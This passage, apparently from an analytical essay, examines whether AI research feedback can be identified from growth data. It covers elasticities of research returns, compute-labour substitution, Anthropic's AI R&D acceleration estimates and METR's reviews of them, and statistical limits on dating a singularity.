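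This is structural non-identifiability. A fall in A would help a little to tell the two explanations apart. If A drops and later climbs back through an old level, a trend can still fit the series, but a pure feedback law can't, because it allows only one slope at each level of A. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production*, so no exact law of the form f(A) describes it.

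### Assumptions that break the tie

Analysts can still separate a trend from feedback if they assume more, usually by restricting the formulas. If the trend has to be exponential and the feedback has to follow a power law, hyperbolic data favour feedback. But that conclusion depends on ruling out trends such as 32/(4−t)³. That formula looks contrived, and it is reasonable to prefer simpler ones, but simple trends can also come very close to a hyperbola. The quadratic in the previous section, whose growth rate rises steadily with the date, typically missed the hyperbola by only about 2 per cent.

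Several series that follow the same law provide more information than one. Two companies that start a year apart trace the same curve a year apart if both follow the same f(A), but make the same gain in the same calendar year if their growth depends on the date instead. This comparison assumes that the companies share one law and do not learn from each other. AI companies hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, so a company that started late may grow quickly for a reason that neither equation includes.

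An outside disturbance like the doubling in year 2 would distinguish a trend from a feedback loop if it changed only A. Such disturbances are rare. For example, a company that suddenly acquires better software has often acquired more people and computing power too.

Growth economists usually replace the date with measured causes, such as the amount of research. They then have to assume they have measured every cause that matters.

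### Adding research effort

Let R be research effort, which combines people, computing power for experiments and any work done by AI. The gain in A now depends on both effort and the existing level:

dA/dt = F(R, A)

Let ε_R be the elasticity of this gain with respect to effort, and ε_A its elasticity with respect to A. In Jones's equation they are λ and 1 − β. Cunningham and colleagues derive how the growth rate of A changes over time. The growth rate is F(R, A)/A, so its logarithm is

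ln g_A = ln F(R, A) − ln A

If R grows at rate g_R, it raises ln F by ε_R g_R a year. Growth in A raises ln F by ε_A g_A a year, but it also raises the ln A that has to be subtracted, by g_A a year. Together,

d ln g_A/dt = ε_R g_R − (1 − ε_A) g_A

The first term is the push from growing effort. If ε_A is below 1, the second term is the drag from ideas becoming harder to find. When growth is steady the two cancel, and

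ε_R / (1 − ε_A) = g_A / g_R

Cunningham and colleagues call the left-hand side the return to research. If research effort and A both triple every year, the return is 1. We cannot learn anything else about the two elasticities from a record of steady growth, because multiplying ε_R and 1 − ε_A by the same number leaves the equation true.

The ratio is popular because it needs only two growth rates. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, compare this with the growth in the number of human researchers, and conclude that feedback could probably outpace diminishing returns. The six-month figure is a compromise between about eight months for training efficiency and about four months for the cost of running a model. The four-month figure includes some savings that did not come from software.

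Even using the ratio assumes that time has no separate effect on growth. If an unmeasured cause raises research productivity at a rate of q per year, steady growth requires ε_R g_R + q = (1 − ε_A) g_A, and the measured g_A/g_R is higher than the true return. In the extreme case, ε_R is zero, so research effort has no effect and the whole record is a trend.

### The same past with different responses

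Suppose effort and A both triple every year. Then ε_R and 1 − ε_A could both be 0.3, or they could both be 1. The return to research is 1 in either case, and the two histories are identical.

Now suppose a company doubles its research effort overnight, and the effort then keeps tripling every year from the new level. If ε_R = 0.3, the growth rate of A immediately rises by 23 per cent, because 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23. If ε_R = 1, the growth rate doubles. The next table shows both cases, assuming constant elasticities.

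| Time after the doubling | Growth rate, 0.3 and 0.3 | Growth rate, 1 and 1 | Level of A, 0.3 and 0.3 | Level of A, 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | +23% | +100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 year | +16% | +20% | 1.23 | 1.67 |
| 3 years | +8% | +2% | 1.57 | 1.96 |
| Long run | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Growth rates are relative to the old growth rate, and levels are multiples of what A would have been without the doubling. A ends up twice as high in both cases because the long-run effect depends only on the ratio, but it gets most of the way there within a year in one case and takes many years in the other.

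The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration also depends only on the ratio, together with one new number. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when A rises by one per cent, with human labour and purchased computing power held fixed. The total elasticity of dA/dt is then ε_A + sε_R. As long as ε_A is below 1, the total exceeds 1 when

s × ε_R / (1 − ε_A) > 1

Past growth rates can therefore give part of the threshold, but not s. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate the threshold with a return to research of about 1. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology raises AI's contribution by getting more research out of each unit of computing power and by shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do.

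The ratio also does not determine how fast an acceleration would unfold. Suppose s is 1.5, so both pairs of elasticities are above the threshold. Each one per cent rise in A then raises the growth rate by 0.15 per cent with the first pair and by 0.5 per cent with the second. If people and hardware stopped growing and A kept growing, starting from its current pace of tripling each year, the model would reach its singularity in about six years with the first pair and in less than two with the second.

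### Inputs that rise along with output

If growth is not steady, the two elasticities can in principle be estimated separately, because two periods with different combinations of g_R and g_A give two equations for two unknowns. In practice this is harder, because research and its results tend to rise together (collinearity).

Erdil and colleagues examined this using American data from 1948 to 2014. They measured output as total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital do not account for, and input as the estimated number of researchers. The two series have a correlation of 0.974. For estimating each exponent separately, a correlation of ρ multiplies the useful sample size by 1 − ρ², so the 67 yearly observations count as only about three.

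Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of Jones's equation with random shocks. They estimated λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51). The ratio λ/β was estimated much more precisely, at about 0.25 (standard error 0.06), provided that λ is positive. The data barely support that condition. If λ were 0, researchers would have no effect on productivity growth, and a test of that hypothesis gave p = 0.13. They conclude that anyone who believes the number of researchers drove American productivity must have other reasons for that belief.

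Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has a better record. The researchers inferred its efficiency from its playing strength between 2013 and 2024, and measured effort by the number of tests run each day on its testing platform. These series are much less correlated, so the researchers could estimate both exponents, and they found a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. This time the test rejected λ = 0 (p = 0.004). When they fitted the models to the first 80 per cent of the record and predicted the rest, the model with research effort did slightly better than the one without it.

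Dividing one growth rate by another can also give a misleading estimate of returns. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its testing by 23 per cent, which suggests a return of 2.4, but the full estimate is 0.83. The division is valid only if growth is steady, and when we put the estimated exponents into the equation for d ln g_A/dt, we find that Stockfish's growth rate should have been falling by about 15 per cent a year.

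| Field | Growth rates divided | Fitted return | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American productivity | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Stockfish | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 90% interval 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 90% interval 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 4.17 | 3.54 | 90% interval 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 90% interval 0.25 to 3.10 |

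The last four rows are much weaker evidence than the first two. Each uses a single figure for efficiency growth and measures research effort by counting paper authors, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions made beforehand. The efficiency figure for logic solvers combines a remark that software had contributed at least as much as hardware with the rule that hardware doubles every two years. Even so, the logic solver row is the only one whose interval lies entirely above 1.

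Two further problems affect even the Stockfish result. First, volunteers may run more tests when the program is improving quickly, so progress may cause effort as well as result from it. Second, the result depends on whose work is counted, which could be only the people working on leading chess engines or everyone who studies game-playing programs. In a young field the narrower group often grows much faster, so counting only that group makes the return to research look lower.

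### Labour and computing power

Research effort combines inputs that have grown together. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how easily researchers can substitute for computing power in AI research. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises computing power per researcher when wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of computing. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions.

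In their model, tripling both labour and computing power triples research effort whatever the value of σ, so a history in which both inputs triple every year contains no information about σ. But σ matters a great deal once AI multiplies labour on fixed hardware. If the two inputs start with equal weight, ten times the labour raises effort 4.6-fold when σ is 2.58, 1.8-fold when σ is 0.5, and not at all when σ is zero. At 0.5, extra labour can at most double research effort. Explosive growth on fixed hardware then requires ε_A to exceed 1, in which case a fixed human workforce would be enough to cause it. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

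They estimated σ from price changes at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Their first version uses total research computing power and gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Since σ can't be negative in their model, this means zero in practice. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, which favours the first result. But the companies' models grew so much larger that the price of an experiment near that size rose faster than wages, which produces the second.

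The data can't support a choice between a steady trend and a feedback loop. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research computing power, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but a changing ratio could distort both results.

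The second version is affected most, because it in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Training computing power also appears on both sides of its regression, as a control and, divided by three, in the quantity being explained, so its close fit (R² = 0.98) is much less impressive. The first version is also fragile, because its estimate falls to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when computing prices are calculated differently.

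### Progress as a residual

Researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly. They take the improvement in AI systems, subtract what additional training computing power should have produced, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the way economists calculate total factor productivity. Any error in the estimated effect of computing power therefore carries over into the estimate of algorithmic progress. Erdil and colleagues mention two estimates of China's productivity growth after 1978, one of 3.6 per cent a year and the other close to zero. They differ largely because they are based on different figures for economic output.

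*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) provides a widely used estimate for AI, which implies that training efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Its main model assumes that a better algorithm multiplies efficiency by the same factor in small and large training runs. The paper also tested models in which new algorithms change how steeply performance improves with scale, but the effect was negligible, so the main model omits it.

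Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small language models, removing or replacing one component at a time, and measuring how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same performance. Most changes reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes since the LSTM, the type of network that preceded today's Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 that multiplying their separate gains would give. Even including published estimates for innovations they did not test, the total reduction at small scale was below a factor of 100.

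They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The Transformers needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTMs to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they found that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 352. Balancing model size and training data better cuts it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two advances make up 88 per cent of a reconstructed total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold.

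The training budgets of notable models have grown about fourfold a year, so a gain that depends only on the budget looks like a gain over time. This is the same relabelling as in the proof, with computing power in place of A. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate it with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same improved design. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. If research effort triples every year, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives a return to research of about 0.4 when the baseline is LSTMs and zero when it is ordinary Transformers.

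The exact multipliers are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured slope for LSTMs becomes a large error when extrapolated to the scale of 2023. The reconstruction also falls short of the older estimate by a factor of 6.5 and leaves out the later training methods for reasoning.

If most of the gain does depend on scale, algorithmic progress could slow sharply once computing power stops growing, even with far more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that developers looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more computing power. With a fixed budget they might have looked for different ones, and past data do not show what they would have found.

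### AI labour missing from the count

The return to research also comes out too high if the measure of effort leaves out work done by AI. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, which is defensible for most of the period they study but would not be today. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their figure for research effort because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it spends on such work, and the amount is probably still small.

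A small share can matter when it grows this fast. If companies minimise their costs, the growth of research effort is the average growth of its inputs, weighted by spending. A hundredfold rise in six months is a growth rate of 9.2 a year. If AI work made up 5 per cent of spending and all other inputs tripled every year, effort would grow at about 1.5 a year instead of 1.1. With A also tripling every year, the estimated return to research would fall from 1 to about 0.7. The corrected figure is only a rough guide because such a sudden change is not steady growth, but leaving out AI work clearly makes the estimate too high.

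The omission can also lead a forecaster to count the same feedback twice. If AI already does part of the research, it has raised g_A, and a forecaster who counts only people and experiments will mistake AI's contribution for a higher return on those inputs. If the forecaster then multiplies this inflated return by the effect of AI labour, they count AI's contribution again, and could put the process above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration when it is below.

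## What an upward bend does and does not say about feedback

An upward bend in the log-growth curve measures feedback only if nothing else changes the growth rate, and few real records meet that condition. The curve can therefore bend noticeably when feedback is weak, or stay straight when it is fairly strong.

### When the bend measures feedback

Let E be the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A. Let X stand for exogenous inputs, such as human researchers and purchased computing power, which grow at rate g_X, and let ε_X be the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to them. The growth rate g of A then changes according to

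d ln g/dt = (E − 1)g + ε_X g_X

This is the previous section's equation for research effort, with the part of effort that depends on A moved into E. If the inputs are constant, the last term is zero and g rises exactly when E is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use the same threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The size of the bend then gives E. For example, if the growth rate rises by 7 per cent every time A doubles, E is 1.1, because 2^0.1 is about 1.07.

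The equation also assumes that A acts on research without delay and that no unmeasured cause makes researchers more productive. The measure of A has to stay the same throughout, since a change of scale can create a bend by itself. Even if all these conditions hold, the result applies only to the levels of A in the record.

AI progress does not meet the condition on inputs, because the training budgets of notable models have grown about fourfold a year. When inputs grow, the last term pushes the curve upward whatever the value of E.

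### Inputs that grow faster, and the catch-up afterwards

This example uses Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 and assumes that only people do research. E is therefore 0.5, far below the threshold. The workforce has been growing at 0.5 a year and A at 1.0 a year. The next table shows two changes in hiring. In the first, workforce growth rises by 0.1 every year. In the second, it doubles at the start and then stays constant.

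| Year | Workforce growth, rising steadily | Growth rate of A | Workforce growth, one step | Growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.0 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.16 | 1.0 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.0 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.52 | 1.0 | 1.96 |

When workforce growth rises steadily, the doubling time of A falls from about eight months to five and a half. If hiring stopped in year 4, the growth rate would halve within 16 months.

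The single step is easier to misread. After it, A accelerates for three years as its growth rate rises toward 2.0, the value that the new rate of hiring can sustain. An analyst whose record starts just after the step would see this acceleration alongside a workforce growing at a constant rate, and might well conclude that feedback was driving A. Acceleration therefore points to feedback only if input growth was constant for some time before the record began, as well as during it.

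### Sums of steady exponentials

A total can accelerate even though none of its parts does. Suppose one company's revenue triples every year and a smaller company's grows tenfold.

| Year | Larger company | Smaller company | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 270 | 100 | 370 | 3.7-fold |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,810 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 2,430 | 10,000 | 12,430 | 6.9-fold |
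| 4 | 7,290 | 100,000 | 107,290 | 8.6-fold |

The growth rate of a total is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares. Faster parts gain share, so the average rises. If s_i is the share of part i and g_i its constant growth rate, then

dg/dt = Σ s_i (g_i − g)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the growth rates. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all parts grow at the same rate. A sum of exponentials with different growth rates therefore always bends upward on a logarithmic scale. The sum has no singularity, because its growth rate never exceeds that of its fastest-growing part.

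The remedy is to plot the parts separately, if the data allow it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* does this for the revenue of the leading AI companies. The total seems to be accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth Todd expects may slow to the pace of the field now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

### A frontier that changes leader

Charts of AI progress often show only the systems that set a record. Suppose one method of building AI systems doubles their performance every year. A newer method starts at a sixteenth of the older one's performance but doubles every six months. The newer method catches up after four years, and from then on the record doubles every six months instead of every year. The curve of records bends upward even though each method improved at a constant rate throughout.

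The highest of several straight lines always forms a convex curve, because only a steeper line can overtake the one currently on top. If faster methods keep arriving, the corners where one line overtakes another may be too small to notice, and the records can follow a smooth, continuing bend. Any convex curve is the upper edge of its own tangent lines.

The change of pace in the ECI around 2024 partly fits this description. Reasoning systems were the faster method, but they also brought a one-off jump. The shape of the records doesn't show why a faster method became available. If AI systems helped to find it, feedback contributed to the bend.

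### Feedback behind a straight line

When growth is steady, the two terms in the equation for g cancel, and

g = ε_X g_X / (1 − E)

Suppose ε_X is 1 and AI help with research raises E from 0.5 to 0.75.

| Total elasticity E | Growth of exogenous inputs | Steady growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each row plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In the middle row, AI's help accounts for half of the growth, but an analyst whose data begin after growth has settled would see no bend. In the last row, the growth rate need not change at any point if the growth of inputs halves as the feedback strengthens. Increasing difficulty can also hide feedback. If AI labour adds 0.25 to E while the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts 0.25, E does not change.

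If E is above 1 and the exogenous inputs are not shrinking, the equation implies that the growth rate will rise. A straight trend is therefore evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, as far as the statistical power of the data allows. This inference can fail if better AI takes time to improve research, because the equation assumes an immediate effect.

### A reproduction number for research

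*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes a delay in its model of feedback. It measures capability on a logarithmic scale, x, which rises by one unit when the cost of a fixed set of research tasks falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. The pace of progress is the product of three factors: a baseline rate set by people and resources, a factor that shrinks as the remaining improvements become harder, and a factor that grows with the capability AI systems had τ years earlier. The delay, τ, is the time an improvement takes to improve research through a successor system.

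Three further quantities determine the strength of the loop. The recursive gain a is the rise in the logarithm of research productivity that one more unit of x could bring. The closure χ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, integration and training. The hardening rate σ is the rate at which the logarithm of research productivity falls, per unit of x, because the easier improvements have gone. They combine into

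R = χa/σ

R works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. Without delay, E equals 1 + χa − σ, so R exceeds 1 exactly when the total elasticity does.

The example from the first section, with AI labour on fixed hardware, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, corresponds to a = 1 and σ = 0.5. If 60 per cent of the gain survives the pipeline, R is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. For a process close to the threshold, Burtsev finds that small improvements amplify at a rate of about

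vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

where v is the current pace of progress in units of x per year. With v = 2, vσ is 1 a year. If the delay is half a year, the rate is

1 × 0.2 / (1 + 1 × 1.2 × 0.5) = 0.2/1.6 = 0.125 a year

Without the delay, the growth rate would be 0.2 a year. At 0.125 a year, an initial lead takes five and a half years to double. The pace of progress also rises at about this rate, or roughly 13 per cent in the first year. Over 21 months, this would raise the ECI's pace from 15 points a year to just under 19, if its points track x. The quadratic test on the ECI's reasoning systems, which also covered 21 months, had a standard error of 4.3 points a year, so it would usually miss a process that had already crossed the threshold.

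More research effort speeds up the amplification, but only to a limit of ln R/τ, or 0.36 a year in this example. To go faster, companies have to shorten the development cycle or strengthen the loop. In the basic model, extra people and computing power raise v without changing R, because they scale the feedback and the drag by the same factor. Progress can therefore be very fast with R below 1 or slow with R above 1, and Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that a process has crossed the threshold.

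That conclusion is about speed. An upward bend is better evidence of feedback than speed is, but in this model, too, it identifies R only if the baseline rate stays constant.

The paper's simulations also show that crossing the threshold need not lead to a runaway. Improvements get harder as x approaches the limit of the current research paradigm, which eventually pushes R below 1 again. In one scenario, R rises modestly above 1 and falls back well before the system reaches a marker labelled AGI (artificial general intelligence). The system still reaches the marker after 13 years instead of 24. In another, R never exceeds 1, and feedback makes the system reach the marker less than three years sooner. These times illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, because nobody has direct estimates of a, χ or σ.

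A record from a single company can miss part of the feedback loop. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at that company and 0.4 at the other. Each company's own reproduction number is below the threshold of 1, but the number for the pair is 1.1. Burtsev proves the general result for any number of organisations with transfers between them.

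### Automation at Anthropic and the steady index

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Meanwhile, the leading score on the ECI has kept rising by about 15 points a year.

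Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He cites OpenAI's data on real research tasks, where its models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Extrapolating from the ECI would give GPT-5.6 Sol the same success rate on tasks of about four hours, though Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. He also notes that Anthropic's graph shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of tasks, but completing none autonomously.

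In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noahpinion says that his case also rests on diminishing returns and on the absence of any sign that AI progress has accelerated. The same article cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

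The data on autonomy are weaker evidence than they look. An assistant that never finishes a project alone can still double its users' output, and E includes that increase. Burtsev's closure can also be high when people are involved, as long as they evaluate and integrate AI contributions efficiently.

Other estimates put the loop closer to the threshold than Naam does. Self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent, according to Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. They estimate that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is around 9 per cent, short by a factor of about 1.7. Their estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so the gap is wider if those reports are too optimistic.

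The steady ECI is compatible with a good deal of recent feedback. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would run at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Had that gain in speed built up evenly from February to August, it would have added about 1.3 points to the ECI, less than the roughly three-point uncertainty in a single system's score. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the true gain may be larger, but that gain would have had little time to appear in released systems.

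Large gains for individual researchers can also produce smaller gains in the index. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects both figures to overstate the real gain. Kwa (2026) infers from the code figure that researchers' effective output has more than doubled, assuming code quality has not changed, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Even a doubling would raise the pace of progress by only 31 per cent at first if the elasticity were 0.39, as Erdil and colleagues estimated for the chess program Stockfish. Todd also thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but doubts this is enough for a large acceleration.

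### Anthropic's twofold criterion

Anthropic treats a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, attributable to AI, as a warning threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, but still by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed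 the early warning threshold.

Three later publications estimated the total acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put it at 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. In November, METR's review of Anthropic's internal data produced the 1.9 figure discussed earlier. According to Infobae, the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models, so it doesn't show that progress sped up between the two estimates.

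Unreleased models also help to explain why the public record looks straighter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models METR reviewed finished training between July and October 2026. Looking only at released models, thezvi considers it defensible to see one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's own index fits that description, with Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months of progress, and the later but weaker Claude Opus 4.7 only one point above it.

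METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which removes one of the main sources of false positives. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but outsiders can hardly check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. METR also thinks growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, using that period as the baseline would exaggerate the ratio.

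Taken at face value, these figures imply that AI alone has less than doubled the pace. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone raises it to about 1.7 times. But METR's overall range runs from 1.3 to 3, and at the upper end the same 80 per cent share would give a factor of 2.6. METR also reports that AI's contribution has been growing, so the current factor may be above the average since October 2025. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

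Even a confirmed doubling would not show that E is above 1. In the earlier table, raising E from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the steady growth rate, but growth would still fade if people and computing power stopped increasing. In the example with R = 1.2, E is already 1.1, yet the pace takes about five years to double. Anthropic could therefore meet its criterion without self-sustaining acceleration, or reach self-sustaining acceleration years before it meets the criterion.

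## Estimating the date of a singularity from a short record

If growth is hyperbolic, two growth rates and the time between them are enough to date the singularity. Along dA/dt = kA^r the growth rate is g = kA^(r−1), and differentiating it gives dg/dt = (r−1)g². This is the same as

d(1/g)/dt = −(r−1)

The right-hand side is constant, so 1/g falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. The doubling time, ln 2 divided by g, does the same. Suppose the growth rate rose by a factor ρ over a record of T years. The doubling time then fell to 1/ρ of its starting value, losing a share 1 − 1/ρ in T years. At the same pace, the remaining share of 1/ρ will be gone after another

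T/(ρ − 1)

years. The exponent r cancels out, so the analyst doesn't need to know it.

| Rise in the growth rate over six years, ρ | Years from the end of the record to the singularity |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1.6 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 30 |
| 1.1 | 60 |
| 1 or less | none |

An error of 0.1 in ρ changes the estimated date by about three months at the top of the table and by thirty years near the bottom.

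### An interval with no upper end

In the quadratic fitted to METR's sixteen record-setting systems, growth rises from 1.05 to 1.67 a year over the six years to November 2025. That makes ρ about 1.6, which puts the singularity in late 2035. (The end slopes of a quadratic only approximate those of a hyperbola, but noise matters far more here.)

To see how uncertain this date is, write it as a fraction. Counted from the middle of the record, the singularity lies

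T × (average growth rate) / (rise in the growth rate)

years ahead, or 6 × 1.36/0.63 = 13 years. The average growth rate is well measured. The rise has a standard error of 0.29, so its true value could be close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a date in the remote future.

Fieller's theorem, named after the British statistician Edgar Fieller, gives a confidence interval for such a ratio. Let a and b be independent, normally distributed estimates with standard errors s_a and s_b. The interval for the ratio of their true values contains every trial value θ for which

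|a − θb| ≤ z√(s_a² + θ²s_b²)

where z is the usual threshold, about 2 for 95 per cent confidence. If b is more than z standard errors from zero, the interval has two ends. If it is not, arbitrarily large values of θ pass the test, and the interval has no upper end.

The bend in METR's record is only just significant, so the 95 per cent interval for the date of a singularity is very wide, running from 2029 to many centuries from now. Without GPT-3.5, the bend is not significant, and the interval starts around 2030 and has no end. It then also includes the possibility that growth is steady or slowing and there will be no singularity.

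Waiting for a statistically significant bend before announcing a date does not solve the problem. With this record's length, noise and average growth, the bend is significant only if the formula puts the singularity less than about ten years away. An analyst who follows this rule will therefore never announce a date further away than that, even if the true date is a century away.

### Why no other method fixes this

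The more familiar way to express uncertainty is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. For METR's record, the standard approximation gives a range from 2023 to 2048. Part of that range lies before the data end, and it excludes every date after 2048 even though the data do not rule out later dates, so it only looks more informative than Fieller's interval.

The fault is not specific to this approximation. Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang proved in 1987 that no confidence interval can have both a positive confidence level and a finite expected length in a class of problems that includes ratios whose denominator may be arbitrarily close to zero. The confidence level here is the lowest chance of covering the truth across all possible true values.

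Jean-Marie Dufour extended the result in 1997 to a wide range of econometric models. A valid 95 per cent confidence set for such a parameter must sometimes be unbounded. When the true value is close to the point where the data cannot identify the parameter, the set must be unbounded about 95 per cent of the time. If a method always returns finite intervals, the confidence level it can guarantee is zero, whatever its nominal level.

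Suppose a method for dating a singularity always returns a finite interval, and that in 99 per cent of records with steady growth this interval ends within 500 years. If the true singularity is 10,000 years away, the growth rate rises by only 0.06 per cent over six years, so the records look just like those of steady growth. Nearly all the intervals will therefore still end within 500 years and miss the true date.

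Some estimated dates are still useful despite these theorems, because Fieller's interval is finite and can be narrow when the growth rate has clearly multiplied. In other cases it is better to report the rise in the growth rate, which always has a finite interval. For METR's record, that interval runs from about zero to 1.3 a year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *From AGI to ASI* that uncertainty in AI forecasts grows so quickly under exponential or hyperbolic growth that a mean or median prediction may be of little use for decisions.

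### Levels that nobody has observed

Fieller's interval allows for noise, but it assumes that growth follows the same power law all the way to infinity. Ord drops this assumption and considers any law of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f is always positive. A small gain dA then takes dA/f(A) years, and adding up these times gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the present level A₀ to infinity

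A reaches infinity at t* if this integral is finite, and otherwise there is no singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = kA^r with r above 1, the integral equals 1/((r−1)g₀), the formula from the first section.

If f(A) = A ln A, with A in units that make the logarithm positive, substituting u = ln A turns the integral into ∫ du/u, which grows without limit. A therefore never reaches infinity at a finite date. Instead, ln A grows exponentially, so A is a double exponential function of time. The elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is 1 + 1/ln A, which is always above 1, so the process always meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. But the elasticity falls towards 1 as A grows, from 1.22 at A = 100 to 1.05 at A = 100 million, fast enough to prevent a singularity.

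A slightly faster law, f(A) = A(ln A)², does produce a singularity, although its elasticity also falls towards 1. So even knowing the value that the elasticity approaches would not always be enough to determine whether there is a singularity.

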